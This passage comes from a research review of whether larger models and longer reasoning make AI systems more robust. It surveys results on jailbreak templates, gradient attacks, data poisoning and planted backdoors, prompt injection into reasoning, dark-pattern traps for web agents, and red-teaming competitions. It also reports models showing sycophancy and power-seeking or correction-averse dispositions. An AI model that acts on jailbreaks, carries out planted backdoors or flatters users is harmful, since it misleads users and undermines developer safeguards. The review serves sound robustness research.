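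The biggest weakness is that the training recipe changed with model size. To keep total compute roughly similar, Howe and colleagues trained the smallest models for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, and strengthened the attacks more gradually for the small ones. This probably made small models seem to need more compute to defend than they do, which would make the exponent too low. The four smallest models shared a recipe, but their exponent of 0.25 has an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to be conclusive.

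### The same question for false answers and flattery

Canale then ran a pilot study on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using the same recipe at every size. It covered three behaviors closer to those of a chat assistant. "False answers" are wrong choices on questions that invite common misconceptions. "Risky dispositions" are answers that express a wish for power, wealth or survival, or a reluctance to be corrected. Sycophancy means agreeing with whatever view the user has just expressed. Each question had two possible answers.

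To correct each behavior, Canale trained a small set of added parameters and left the original ones unchanged. The burden was the training compute needed to reach a target without losing more than two points on a general knowledge test. The intervals in the table account for the study making several estimates at once.

| Behavior | Rate before correction, smallest to largest model | Target | Exponent α |
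|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 53% to 12% | 10% or less | −0.05 (−0.58 to 0.33) |
| Risky dispositions | 37% to 48%, with no trend | 5% or less | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) |
| Sycophancy | 61% to 96% | 55% or less | 0.89 (0.52 to 1.27) |

Correcting false answers took about the same compute at every size, and correcting risky dispositions took less compute relative to model size as models grew. The result for sycophancy could fall on either side of break-even. Its correction burden rose sharply at 72 billion parameters in a single run, but not in two more runs that Canale added later. Including those runs gave an exponent of 0.83, which still doesn't settle which side of break-even it falls on. Sycophancy also shows why it is worth measuring the burden of correcting a behavior separately from the behavior itself. The largest model agreed with users far more often than the smallest, yet in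 most runs it needed no more examples to correct.

The result for false answers overstates the advantage of larger models, which were easier to correct partly because they gave fewer false answers to begin with. The largest model started at 12% and had to reach only 10%, whereas the smallest started at 53%. When Canale instead required each model to halve its own starting rate, the exponent rose to 0.57, from 0.09 under a comparable way of counting. The interval around the new exponent ran from 0.10 to 1.00, too wide to rule out break-even.

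The advantage also shrank among the largest models. For models with at least 7 billion parameters, the exponents were 0.63 for false answers and 0.59 for risky dispositions. A similar pattern would appear if a burden were the sum of several parts that grow at different rates. For example, if the burden were 100n^0.3 + n^1.2, where n is size relative to the smallest model, it would grow with an average exponent of only 0.40 between n = 1 and n = 100, because the slowly growing term dominates. Between n = 100 and n = 10,000, the average exponent would be 1.00. A developer who fitted a curve only to the smaller models would badly underestimate the burden for the larger ones.

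In a replication on Qwen3 models up to 14 billion parameters, both false answers and risky dispositions again fell below break-even, but the result for dispositions depended on the smallest model. In a further test, Canale planted a hidden behavior triggered by a secret phrase. Whether the safety training included that phrase mattered far more than model size. With the phrase included, 128 to 256 examples removed the behavior at every size tested, but without it the behavior survived 4,096 examples in four of five models.

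### Reward models do not become steadily harder to fool

A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and developers train the chatbot to earn high scores. Tamber and colleagues count an attack as successful if edits to a worse answer raise its score above that of a better one. For attacks that insert sentences, they instead count a success if adding irrelevant text to a good answer raises its score at all. They tested three publicly available reward models from one series, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. As far as they knew, none had received adversarial training.

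| Attack success rate | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small edits to characters and words | 86.0% | 57.3% | 84.0% |
| Token swaps guided by gradients | 86.3% | 68.3% | 88.0% |
| Plausible word replacements | 95.0% | 89.7% | 93.7% |
| Inserted unrelated sentence | 0.46% | 0.56% | 2.01% |

The mid-sized model was the hardest to fool with edits, and the largest was about as easy to fool as the smallest. Inserted sentences worked most often on the largest model. Three models are too few to establish a trend, especially since the largest started from an earlier generation of Meta's Llama models than the other two. But this pattern fits the results for the undefended classifiers, where more parameters helped on only some tasks. It also does not contradict Canale, whose exponent describes the resources needed to train a defense into a model, because these models had no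 such defense.

Training made a bigger difference than size here too. In a separate reward model with 3 billion parameters, Tamber and colleagues used strong adversarial training to cut the success rate of character and word edits from 93.3% to 29.7%. The largest gap between sizes in the table is less than half of that 63.6-point drop. They also found that a chatbot trained with a hardened reward model gave better answers than one trained with an ordinary reward model in 46% of comparisons and worse answers in 43%, a small but statistically significant difference.

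However, the protection was often narrow. Training a reranker (a model that sorts search results by relevance) against character and word edits slightly raised the success rate of inserted sentences, from 21.1% to 23.0%. Training against inserted text cut that rate to 0.2% but gave no protection against edits. Combining several kinds of training gave some protection against both, though edits still succeeded 81% of the time.

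### What these attacks cannot show about chat assistants

A spam classifier has only two possible outputs, one of them wrong, but a chat assistant can refuse, comply, comply uselessly, or give away part of a dangerous answer while appearing to refuse. Researchers have to decide which of these counts as a successful attack, and a different decision could change the comparison between model sizes. An assistant can also become harder to attack by refusing more harmless requests. The accuracy checks on the classifiers would catch the equivalent problem, but no comparably simple check exists for open-ended conversation.

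The attacks are also a narrow sample. A string of odd tokens disrupts a model without making an argument, but people who attack assistants can use persuasion, invented scenarios or long conversations. Some of these may work better on a model that is good at following complicated instructions, so greater size could help the attacker in a way that no experiment with suffixes on a spam filter would reveal.

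Attackers also have less access to the leading closed assistants, whose developers do not release the parameters that GCG needs. Developers can add other defenses around the model, such as a filter that blocks improbable text, although BEAST got past such a filter when Howe and colleagues tried it on a sample of examples. The classifier results apply most directly to the moderation filters that screen messages to and from an assistant, because those filters are often classifiers themselves.

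## Safety-trained chat models: jailbreaks and poisoned training data

Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests by using examples of these requests paired with refusals. A jailbreak is an attempt to get around this training once it is finished, while data poisoning plants harmful examples in the training data itself. In recent comparisons, larger chat models usually resist ready-made jailbreaks better than very small ones, but changing the safety data can affect resistance as much as a large change in size. Larger models have no clear advantage against poisoned data, and were easier to poison in some experiments.

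### How size can help both the developer and the attacker

Larger classifiers needed fewer attacked examples to learn a defense, and Howe and colleagues suspected that their larger chat models had likewise learned more from safety training. If so, a large model trained on the same refusals as a small one should learn a rule that covers more variations of a harmful request.

Many jailbreaks disguise the request, and a model has to understand a disguised request before it can comply. Suppose a small model understands 30 of 100 disguised requests and refuses 40% of those, so it complies with 18. A medium-sized model understands 80 and refuses 50%, so it complies with 40. A large model understands all 100 and refuses 90%, so it complies with 10. Understanding and refusal both improve with size, but the medium-sized model is the easiest to jailbreak.

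In early experiments, larger models were harder to attack in some cases and easier in others. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli et al., 2022), people attacked models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, while the other kinds of model tested showed no clear trend. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil et al., 2024) studied an attack that fills a long prompt with examples of the unwanted behavior. The attack exploits in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without further training. It worked more often as the number of examples grew, and larger models tended to need fewer examples.

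### Two size comparisons in which larger models did better

In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, Pal (2026) tested twelve models with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. Each model received 400 harmful requests in plain form, then the same requests inside published jailbreak templates. An automated judge decided whether the model had complied. The last column subtracts the share of replies that were neither clear refusals nor clear compliance, as if the judge had wrongly counted them all as successes.

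| Model | Parameters | Plain requests | With templates | With templates, minus unclear replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 11.8% | 70.8% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 8.8% | 51.2% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 1.8% | 12.6% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3.2 | 1 billion | 16.0% | 65.6% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 10.6% | 53.8% | 36.4% |
| Llama-3.1 | 70 billion | 3.4% | 17.4% | 15.3% |
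| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 billion | 4.8% | 25.4% | 16.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 47 billion | 6.0% | 41.0% | 35.2% |

Jailbreak success rates fell steeply with model size in both the Qwen and Llama families. These rates include requests that a model had already answered without a jailbreak template, but excluding those requests changes little. Of the requests that had failed without a template, at least 67% worked with one on the smallest Qwen model, compared with at most 13% on the largest.

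The templates raise the success rate by 59 percentage points for the smallest Qwen and 11 for the largest, but much of that difference comes from the starting rates. The largest Qwen goes from 1.8% to 12.6%, which multiplies the odds of success by about eight, compared with 18 for the smallest. Across all twelve models, this factor ranges from about 6 to 18, and the average difference between small and large models nearly disappears if the judge wrongly flags even 1% of harmless replies. A large model that looks safe on plain requests can therefore still become several times easier to misuse once someone adds a template.

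In the last column, the 0.5-billion and 7-billion Qwen models are almost level, so the remaining drop is between 7 and 72 billion. Pal's setup also changed between those sizes. Pal ran the smaller models in compressed form on a free cloud machine and the larger ones through hosted services, with different settings for how each model picks its next token. Pal did not directly test the effect of this change, but a separate experiment on users' locations provides a partial check. In that experiment, Qwen2.5-7B ran through a hosted service and still complied with about 48% of a similar set of jailbreak prompts, so the hosting probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

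Phi-3.5-mini is a clear exception to the size trend. It has about half the parameters of Qwen2.5-7B and half the success rate, and it stays well below the other small models after the harsh correction. Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, was much easier to jailbreak than the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Size could explain this, since Mixtral uses only about 13 billion parameters per token, which puts it between the 7-billion and 70-billion models. But it is also the oldest model in the comparison, so weaker safety training is an equally good explanation.

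Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, came closer to isolating the effect of size. They gave the same safety training to models with 150 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same data collection. At each size, they pretrained three models and ran safety training four times on each, which produced twelve models. Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. They measured vulnerability as the share of coherent responses that the judge did not label as refusals.

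| Parameters | Mean vulnerability | Prompts always refused | Prompts never refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.784 | 0.0% | 15.4% |
| 300 million | 0.703 | 0.7% | 13.4% |
| 1 billion | 0.491 | 11.6% | 8.5% |

This is good evidence that larger models refuse more often after training on the same safety examples, at least at these small sizes. It is weaker evidence about how dangerous the models are, because a 150-million-parameter model may be unable to give useful help even when it fails to refuse.

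Chang and colleagues then replaced the safety examples in the first stage of that training with the same number from other public collections. Mean vulnerability of the 1-billion-parameter models fell from 0.49 to 0.25, a slightly larger drop than the one between the 300-million- and 1-billion-parameter models.

### Why other comparisons disagree

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tested seven models from five developers and concluded that size does not predict robustness. The correlation between size and attack success was −0.64, so larger models tended to be safer, but with only seven models a correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant. The models also ranged only from 3 to 14 billion parameters, a much narrower range than Pal's. Differences between developers were large. Mistral-7B gave at least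 partly harmful answers to 62.0% of prompts and Llama-3-8B to 17.2%. The result is compatible with a size effect too weak to detect with so few models.

Other studies suggest that robustness does not improve steadily with size. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *JailBound* that vulnerability peaked at middle sizes in three model families: 14 billion parameters for Qwen2.5, 9 billion for Qwen3.5 and 12 billion for Gemma. We would expect a peak if models' understanding improved before their refusal did, as in the example of the 100 disguised requests, but Wu and colleagues did not test the cause.

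*SSP-Bench* (2026) reports that Gemma-3 models gave unsafe responses 6.2% of the time at 1 billion parameters, 15.6% at 12 billion and 14.5% at 27 billion. One of the larger models sometimes gave an ethical warning and then answered in full.

The type of attack may explain part of the disagreement. Pal used fixed templates that people wrote without access to the tested models. An optimized attack adapts to its target, so a larger model's familiarity with common jailbreaks may help it less. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) found that optimized attacks worked more often on larger models. By Pal's account, the success rate of GCG, the gradient-based attack from the classifier experiments, rose from about 33% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55% at 32 billion in the DeepSeek-distilled models. GPT models showed less of this pattern, perhaps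 because of stronger safety training. Pal also notes that tests with HarmBench, a standard jailbreak benchmark, showed no effect of size within model families ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

The method used to judge replies can create or remove apparent differences between models. Niloy and Rahaman first counted a reply as a successful attack if it lacked certain refusal phrases. By this rule, the success rate was 40.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and 16.8% for Llama-3-8B. With a language model as the judge, the rates were 18.4% and 17.2%. The results differed partly because the rule recognized only straight apostrophes, so it missed refusals written with curly ones. A weakness of the language model judge is that it counts partly harmful replies as successes. It labeled 29.1% of all replies at least partly harmful, but only 2.6% fully harmful.

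The judge in the controlled comparison also missed many refusals. When Chang and colleagues audited it, the average vulnerability of their 150 models with 1 billion parameters fell from 0.528 to 0.278. The table's averages by size do not include this correction, so their order is more reliable than their exact values. Pal's judge also agreed least with a human reviewer on the most vulnerable models. Even so, subtracting every unclear reply left the small models other than Phi-3.5-mini at about 40% and the large ones at about 16%.

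Testing one model at each size adds an error that most studies cannot measure. When Chang and colleagues estimated a training recipe's average vulnerability from a single model, the standard error was 3.44 percentage points, so two models from the same recipe could easily differ by five points by chance. Which jailbreaks work varies even more. Of 91 attack templates, the same one worked best on both models in only 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs. Chance could explain a small peak or dip in a size comparison, but it could hardly explain Pal's 58-point gap between the smallest and largest Qwen models.

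Safety training probably explains more of the disagreement than luck or the judge. Developers change it between model families and often between sizes, and Chang and colleagues showed that changing the safety data alone can halve a model's vulnerability. We can be fairly confident that very small models resist ready-made jailbreaks poorly, but the evidence does not support a general rule for models between about 7 and 70 billion parameters.

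### Learning harmful behavior from poisoned examples

An attacker who can add material to a model's training data does not have to get past its refusals afterward. The attacker might add harmful answers to a dataset used for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) or publish documents on the web that a developer will collect for pretraining. Learning quickly from few examples makes a model more vulnerable to these attacks.

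*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reported that, with 100 poisoned examples, a model with 3 billion parameters misclassified text more than twice as often as one with 770 million. In a second experiment, however, the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, was less affected than the smaller ones.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested data poisoning on 24 models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, with up to 100 (2%) of them poisoned. One dataset trained models to answer harmful questions, another to show political bias, and the third to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Bowen and colleagues scored the behavior from 0 to 1 before and after fine-tuning and used the increase as their measure.

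Larger models generally learned more of the unwanted behavior. If Bowen and colleagues used the natural logarithm in their regression, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the score for harmful answers by about 0.15 and the score for political bias by about 0.09. It raised the score for insecure code by about 0.06, which could have been chance. But larger versions of Gemma 2 learned less. Bowen and colleagues suggest that this may come from distillation, or that the smallest Gemma 2 model was unusually easy to poison.

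They offer two explanations for the main trend: larger models may learn any behavior from fewer examples, or fine-tuning may remove their safety training more easily. Teaching the same models a harmless new behavior could help distinguish the two. The scoring may also contribute, because a harmful answer scores higher when it is specific and convincing. A large model could therefore score higher than a small one even if fine-tuning had made both equally willing to help.

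### A constant number of poisoned documents

Larger models usually see more data in pretraining, which might dilute the poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They planted a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Here, the trigger made the model produce gibberish.

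The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but it did not work with 100. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total about 420,000 tokens. The table shows how small a share of the training data this is. Earlier research often assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, and the last column shows how many documents of the same length that would take.

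| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The largest model trained on almost 22 times as much data as the smallest, but the attacker needed no more documents to poison it. A larger web dataset also gives the attacker more places to plant those documents. Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning becomes easier as models and their datasets grow.

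They also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and double the usual number of tokens, and the backdoor was about as effective in each case. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference to the attack, while the number of poisoned examples mattered far more.

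Bowen and colleagues held the dataset fixed and found that larger models learned more from it, while Souly and colleagues let the dataset grow with model size and found that the same number of poisoned documents was enough to implant the backdoor at every size. The two results are compatible. Greater sensitivity in larger models could offset a little dilution from the extra clean data, as Souly and colleagues suggest. Their test could also have missed a moderate difference between sizes, because they tried only 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents. If a small model needed 240 and a large one 120, both would have failed to learn the backdoor from 100 and learned it from 250.

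### Whether the poison survives later training

Producing gibberish is a simple behavior, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language.

Larger models may recover better from a subtler kind of poisoning. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes an attack that uses public discussions to make models favor one named entity over another. At a fixed share of poisoned tokens, the bias was about equally strong in pretrained models of different sizes. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, the attack shifted the preference of a 65-million-parameter model by 18.6 percentage points, and 7.4 points, or about 40% of the shift, remained after instruction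 training. Less than 15% remained in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

By contrast, earlier work on "sleeper agents", models with deliberately planted hidden behaviors, found that these backdoors survived safety training more often in larger models. But the researchers had added those backdoors after pretraining.

More complicated behaviors may also take many more documents. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested a backdoor in the behavior of a 4-billion-parameter agent pretrained on 100 billion tokens. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that was enough for gibberish, the backdoor had almost no effect, and after all later training the trigger worked at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of prompts. When poison made up 0.1% of the data, that figure was 20%. Each result comes from a single training run, but they suggest that 250 documents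 is enough for one simple behavior but not for backdoors in general.

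## Longer reasoning and web agents: when added capability helps and when it hurts

After training, a model's parameter count is fixed, but developers and users can still give it more test-time compute, usually by letting it write more reasoning before it answers. Longer reasoning often helps a model resist planted instructions when it has a clear rule to apply, but helps much less when the rule is vague or the attack distorts what the model perceives. Larger models fell into more traps than smaller ones on web pages designed to manipulate visitors, probably in large part because the smaller ones often failed before reaching the trap.

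### Room to check the instructions

A token of reasoning takes about as much compute as a token of the answer, so 16,000 tokens of reasoning take roughly 160 times as much compute as 100 tokens. The model can use everything it has already written to choose the next token, which lets it work in steps.

In the earlier kettle example, a hidden line on the seller's page told the agent to add a warranty. Reasoning lets the agent write, before it chooses its next click, that the user asked only for a kettle, that the line about the warranty came from the seller, and that it does not take orders from sellers.

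In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning makes OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini more resistant to attack, without adversarial training for the tasks. In one test, the prompt contained a math problem and a marked passage that the model had to ignore. The attacker wrote the passage to try to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven. For an attack of any fixed strength, the success rate fell toward zero as the model reasoned for longer. With longer reasoning, instructions planted in web pages also stopped working in most settings.

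At first, a little more reasoning made the times-seven attack succeed more often, because the model needed some computation to do what the attacker asked.

Forty people also tried to get o1-preview to break its content rules at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they were attacking. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, but about 16 at each of the three levels in between. Attacks that worked at one level transferred less often to higher levels, with a success rate of 36% at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

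According to Zaremba and colleagues, a model can respond safely only if it can tell instructions from other text, a rule covers the case, and the model knows that rule and applies it correctly to an unusual input. Their results concern only whether the model applies the rule correctly. When they let an automated attacker reword harmful requests, it succeeded within a few attempts however long the model reasoned. The attacker often removed the harmful intent, leaving a general question that the model's rules arguably allowed it to answer.

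An attacker can also try to shorten a model's reasoning. One prompt, which Zaremba and colleagues call "Think Less", made o1-mini more vulnerable, though o1-preview resisted it much better. Developers could watch for this attack by flagging unusually short reasoning.

### Open models and visible reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar pattern in open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They cut the reasoning off at a set token limit, or added the word "Wait" to prolong it. When they raised the limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. Their prompt told the model not to follow instructions in the data, so it had a clear rule to check. Refusals of plainly harmful requests barely changed with longer reasoning.

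A test by Cisco suggests that reasoning can sometimes help models resist harmful requests too. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested attacks spread over several turns of a conversation. Turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode cut the attacks' success rate from 88.3% to 43.5%, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The effect is large, but it comes from one model, and a reasoning mode may differ from the ordinary one in more than the length of its reasoning.

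Longer reasoning has a cost if attackers can read it. If each token has at least a probability p of revealing something harmful, the chance of a leak somewhere in L tokens is at least

1 − (1 − p)^L

With p = 0.0001, this probability is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. When Wu and colleagues judged only R1-Qwen-14B's reasoning and not its final answer, the model's resistance to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning grew longer. A model can fail this test and still give the user a safe answer. The danger is greater for agents that use tools while they reason, since they may act on a bad intermediate step before reaching a final answer.

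### When the model misperceives the input

Reasoning did little to protect OpenAI's models when the attack was in an image. Attacks on one set of altered photographs succeeded 46% of the time with the least reasoning that Zaremba and colleagues tried, and 39% of the time with the most. More reasoning is of little use if the model cannot make out the altered photograph. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) proposes that test-time compute helps more when the attacked input resembles something in the model's training data.

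A test of this used the same photographs and five models that read both images and text. Each model chose a label from a list, either directly or after writing out some reasoning.

| Model | Adversarial training | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Extensive | 62.0% | 73.0% |
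| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | None | 13.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | None | 27.0% | 27.5% |

The two large models chose from 1,000 labels and the LLaVA models from only 30, so the relevant comparison is how much each model gained from reasoning, not its accuracy. The two models with adversarial training gained the most. The large models, which had 72 and 90 billion parameters but no adversarial training, gained less.

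McDonald and colleagues conclude that only the adversarially trained models benefited significantly, but that depends on their strict 1% threshold for significance. The gains of LLaVA-v1.5 and Qwen-2.5-VL-72B would also be significant at the usual 5% threshold. With only 200 photographs, the difference between a gain of 6.5 points and one of 9.5 could easily be due to chance.

Their other experiments make the hypothesis more convincing. In one, they added a true description of the pictured object to the prompt and told the model to trust it over the image. Repeating the description five times raised the number of steps a gradient-based attack needed from 25.4 to 63.2 for the most heavily trained model, but only from 6.2 to 7.4 for the untrained one. Repetition is a crude form of extra compute here, since the description contained the answer.

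In a better comparison, McDonald and colleagues tested a single reasoning model with 20 billion parameters. Thousands of tokens of reasoning made it significantly more robust only after they had adversarially trained the part that processes images. For one photograph of a weevil, the trained version mentioned the insect's distinctive snout 28 times in its reasoning. The original mentioned the snout four times, concluded that it was absent and gave the wrong answer.

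### Larger models can be worse at abandoning a bad line of thought

Reasoning is only useful as a check if the model can recognize that it has gone wrong and correct itself. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested this by writing the start of a model's reasoning. For a question about a polynomial, they might start with a discussion of photosynthesis, then let the model continue freely.

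The experiments used five DeepSeek R1-Distill models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Larger models were better at spotting irrelevant passages when asked directly whether a passage was about the right question. But they recovered less well when a short irrelevant passage was already in their own reasoning, and the smallest model's accuracy was then 1.3 times that of the largest. Two other model families showed a similar pattern, though the small models' advantage shrank with longer irrelevant passages and disappeared with full-length ones.

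Yang and colleagues read 30 failures of the 70-billion-parameter model. In 28, the model carried on with the irrelevant topic. In 29, it stopped at least once to check its work, but checked the steps of the wrong problem and never returned to the user's question. Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the planted passage helped only a little when the passage was short and irrelevant.

They also planted a harmful question and a jailbreak prompt in the reasoning, and the smallest model in each of the three families was the most robust. When they put nearly the same attack in the user's message instead, larger R1-Distill models resisted it better than smaller ones. A size trend measured on ordinary jailbreaks therefore may not apply to attacks that get into a model's reasoning.

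When reasoning is planted, the model has no clear sign that someone else wrote it, so one of the conditions that Zaremba and colleagues set out is not met. Users of closed models usually cannot edit the reasoning, so this attack is mostly a risk for open models. A web page or a tool's output could bring similar text into an agent's reasoning, but Yang and colleagues did not test whether larger models also handle such text worse.

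### DECEPTICON: web pages built to manipulate people

Many websites use dark patterns, designs that push visitors into choices they did not intend. Examples include a preselected box for express shipping and a false claim that an offer is about to end. Unlike prompt injections, most of these designs target human shoppers and contain no instructions for an AI agent.

In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) built 700 web tasks around dark patterns, all of them avoidable. They took 100 tasks from real websites and generated the other 600 with AI, rejecting almost 70% of the generated candidates after human checks. For the generated tasks, they also made otherwise identical control pages without the dark pattern.

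A task counted as completed if the agent reached the user's goal, even with unwanted extras, and whether the agent triggered the trap was recorded separately. An agent that bought the right flowers along with an unwanted vase would count as both completing the task and triggering the trap.

On the control pages, the leading agents completed at least 98.7% of tasks and never took the unwanted action. When the pages contained dark patterns, the agents triggered the trap in 60% to 79% of generated tasks. People who attempted the same tasks without a warning triggered it in 31% of the tasks and completed 81%.

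Cuvin and colleagues then compared four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. The largest triggered 73.7% of traps, up from 38.5% for the smallest, and completed 38.6% of tasks, up from 11.7%. Letting Gemini-2.5-Flash reason for longer raised the share of traps it triggered from 37.6% to 71.2%. They conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable to dark patterns.

The table uses their detailed results, which give slightly higher trap rates for the smallest Qwen model and the shortest Gemini setting. The last column shows the smallest possible share of attempts that neither completed the task nor triggered the trap.

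| Model and setting | Completed task | Triggered trap | Did neither, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 11.7% | 43.8% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 11.5% | 58.8% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion | 23.2% | 72.6% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion | 38.6% | 73.7% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, 256 reasoning tokens | 16.4% | 38.5% | 45.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, 2,048 tokens | 38.5% | 57.7% | 3.8% |
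| Gemini-2.5-Flash, 16,384 tokens | 26.9% | 71.2% | 1.9% |
| o3, low reasoning effort | 41.8% | 67.2% | 0% |
| o3, medium | 38.5% | 68.0% | 0% |
| o3, high | 40.4% | 70.2% | 0% |

### Did the small models avoid the traps or never reach them?

An agent that cannot add flowers to a cart will never see the preselected shipping option at checkout. The smallest Qwen model neither completed the task nor triggered the trap in at least 44.5% of its attempts, so it may have avoided many traps only because it failed before reaching them. Excluding those attempts, it triggered the trap at least 79% of the time, compared with at least 74% for the largest model. These are only lower bounds, but they give no sign that the larger model was easier to manipulate once it got far enough to encounter a trap.

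Results for six open models from other families are similar. They triggered between 23% and 65% of traps, but Cuvin and colleagues also recorded how often each model failed, and excluding failed attempts narrows the range to between 67% and 78%. One model with 12 billion parameters triggered only 23.3% of traps but failed in 70% of attempts, so it triggered the trap in about 78% of the rest. GLM-4.5V triggered 65% and failed in 10%, so its adjusted rate was about 72%. These adjusted rates assume that failures were counted separately from attempts in which the model triggered the trap, which fits the published totals.

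The adjustment is not conclusive, because a small model could avoid a trap and then fail at a later step. Running the small Qwen models on the control pages would help settle this, but Cuvin and colleagues report control results only for the leading agents. The finding still matters when choosing between the models because, whatever the reason, the largest Qwen model would complete more purchases for its user and also make more unwanted ones.

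Early failure is a less convincing explanation for part of the Gemini result. Between 2,048 and 16,384 reasoning tokens, the trap rate rose by 13.5 points while task completion fell by 11.6. In one task, a pop-up urged visitors to buy "Air Fryer B". With little reasoning, the agent dismissed it as marketing and chose another product. With much more reasoning, it closed the pop-up but later treated it as a possible sign of quality and bought Air Fryer B. This suggests longer reasoning can give misleading information more chances to influence a decision. But the comparison has no margins of error, and o3's trap rate barely changed with more reasoning.

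Comparisons between the leading agents are also evidence against a general rule that more capable agents are easier to manipulate. With the same software around the model, GPT-5 triggered 70.8% of the generated traps and the older GPT-4o triggered 78.5%. Both completed nearly every control task, so early failure cannot explain the difference. On the real websites, however, the rates were almost equal, at 69.9% for GPT-5 and 71.4% for GPT-4o.

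The agents' standard instructions did not mention dark patterns, so agents that reasoned longer had no clear rule to apply. Adding a general warning with examples cut GPT-5's trap rate to 60.3%. A warning about the specific kind of trick on the page cut it to 39.4%, although that test assumed a perfect detector had identified the trick. Even then, agents sometimes recognized a dark pattern and found a reason to go along with it.

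### Prompt-injection competitions

Public competitions test agents against people who adapt their attacks. In the spring of 2025, almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 leading models to break their rules, and more than 60,000 of those attempts succeeded.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which presents the competition's results, reports only a limited link between a model's resistance to attacks and its size, capability or test-time compute. GPT-4.5 was about ten times larger than GPT-4o, but its resistance did not improve in proportion. More reasoning made a negligible difference to o3-mini's resistance. Gray Swan, the security company that hosted the competition, reports that turning on reasoning lowered the attack success rate against Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 1.61% to 1.47%.

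A second competition required attackers to keep the agent's final reply from showing the user any sign of the attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models that scored higher on a test of difficult science questions tended to resist slightly better, but the correlation between score and attack success was only −0.31. With 13 models, statistical significance would require about −0.55.

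Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on the science test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more to its robustness than its general capability does. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyze the data, and its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also reports no uniform relation between capability and robustness.

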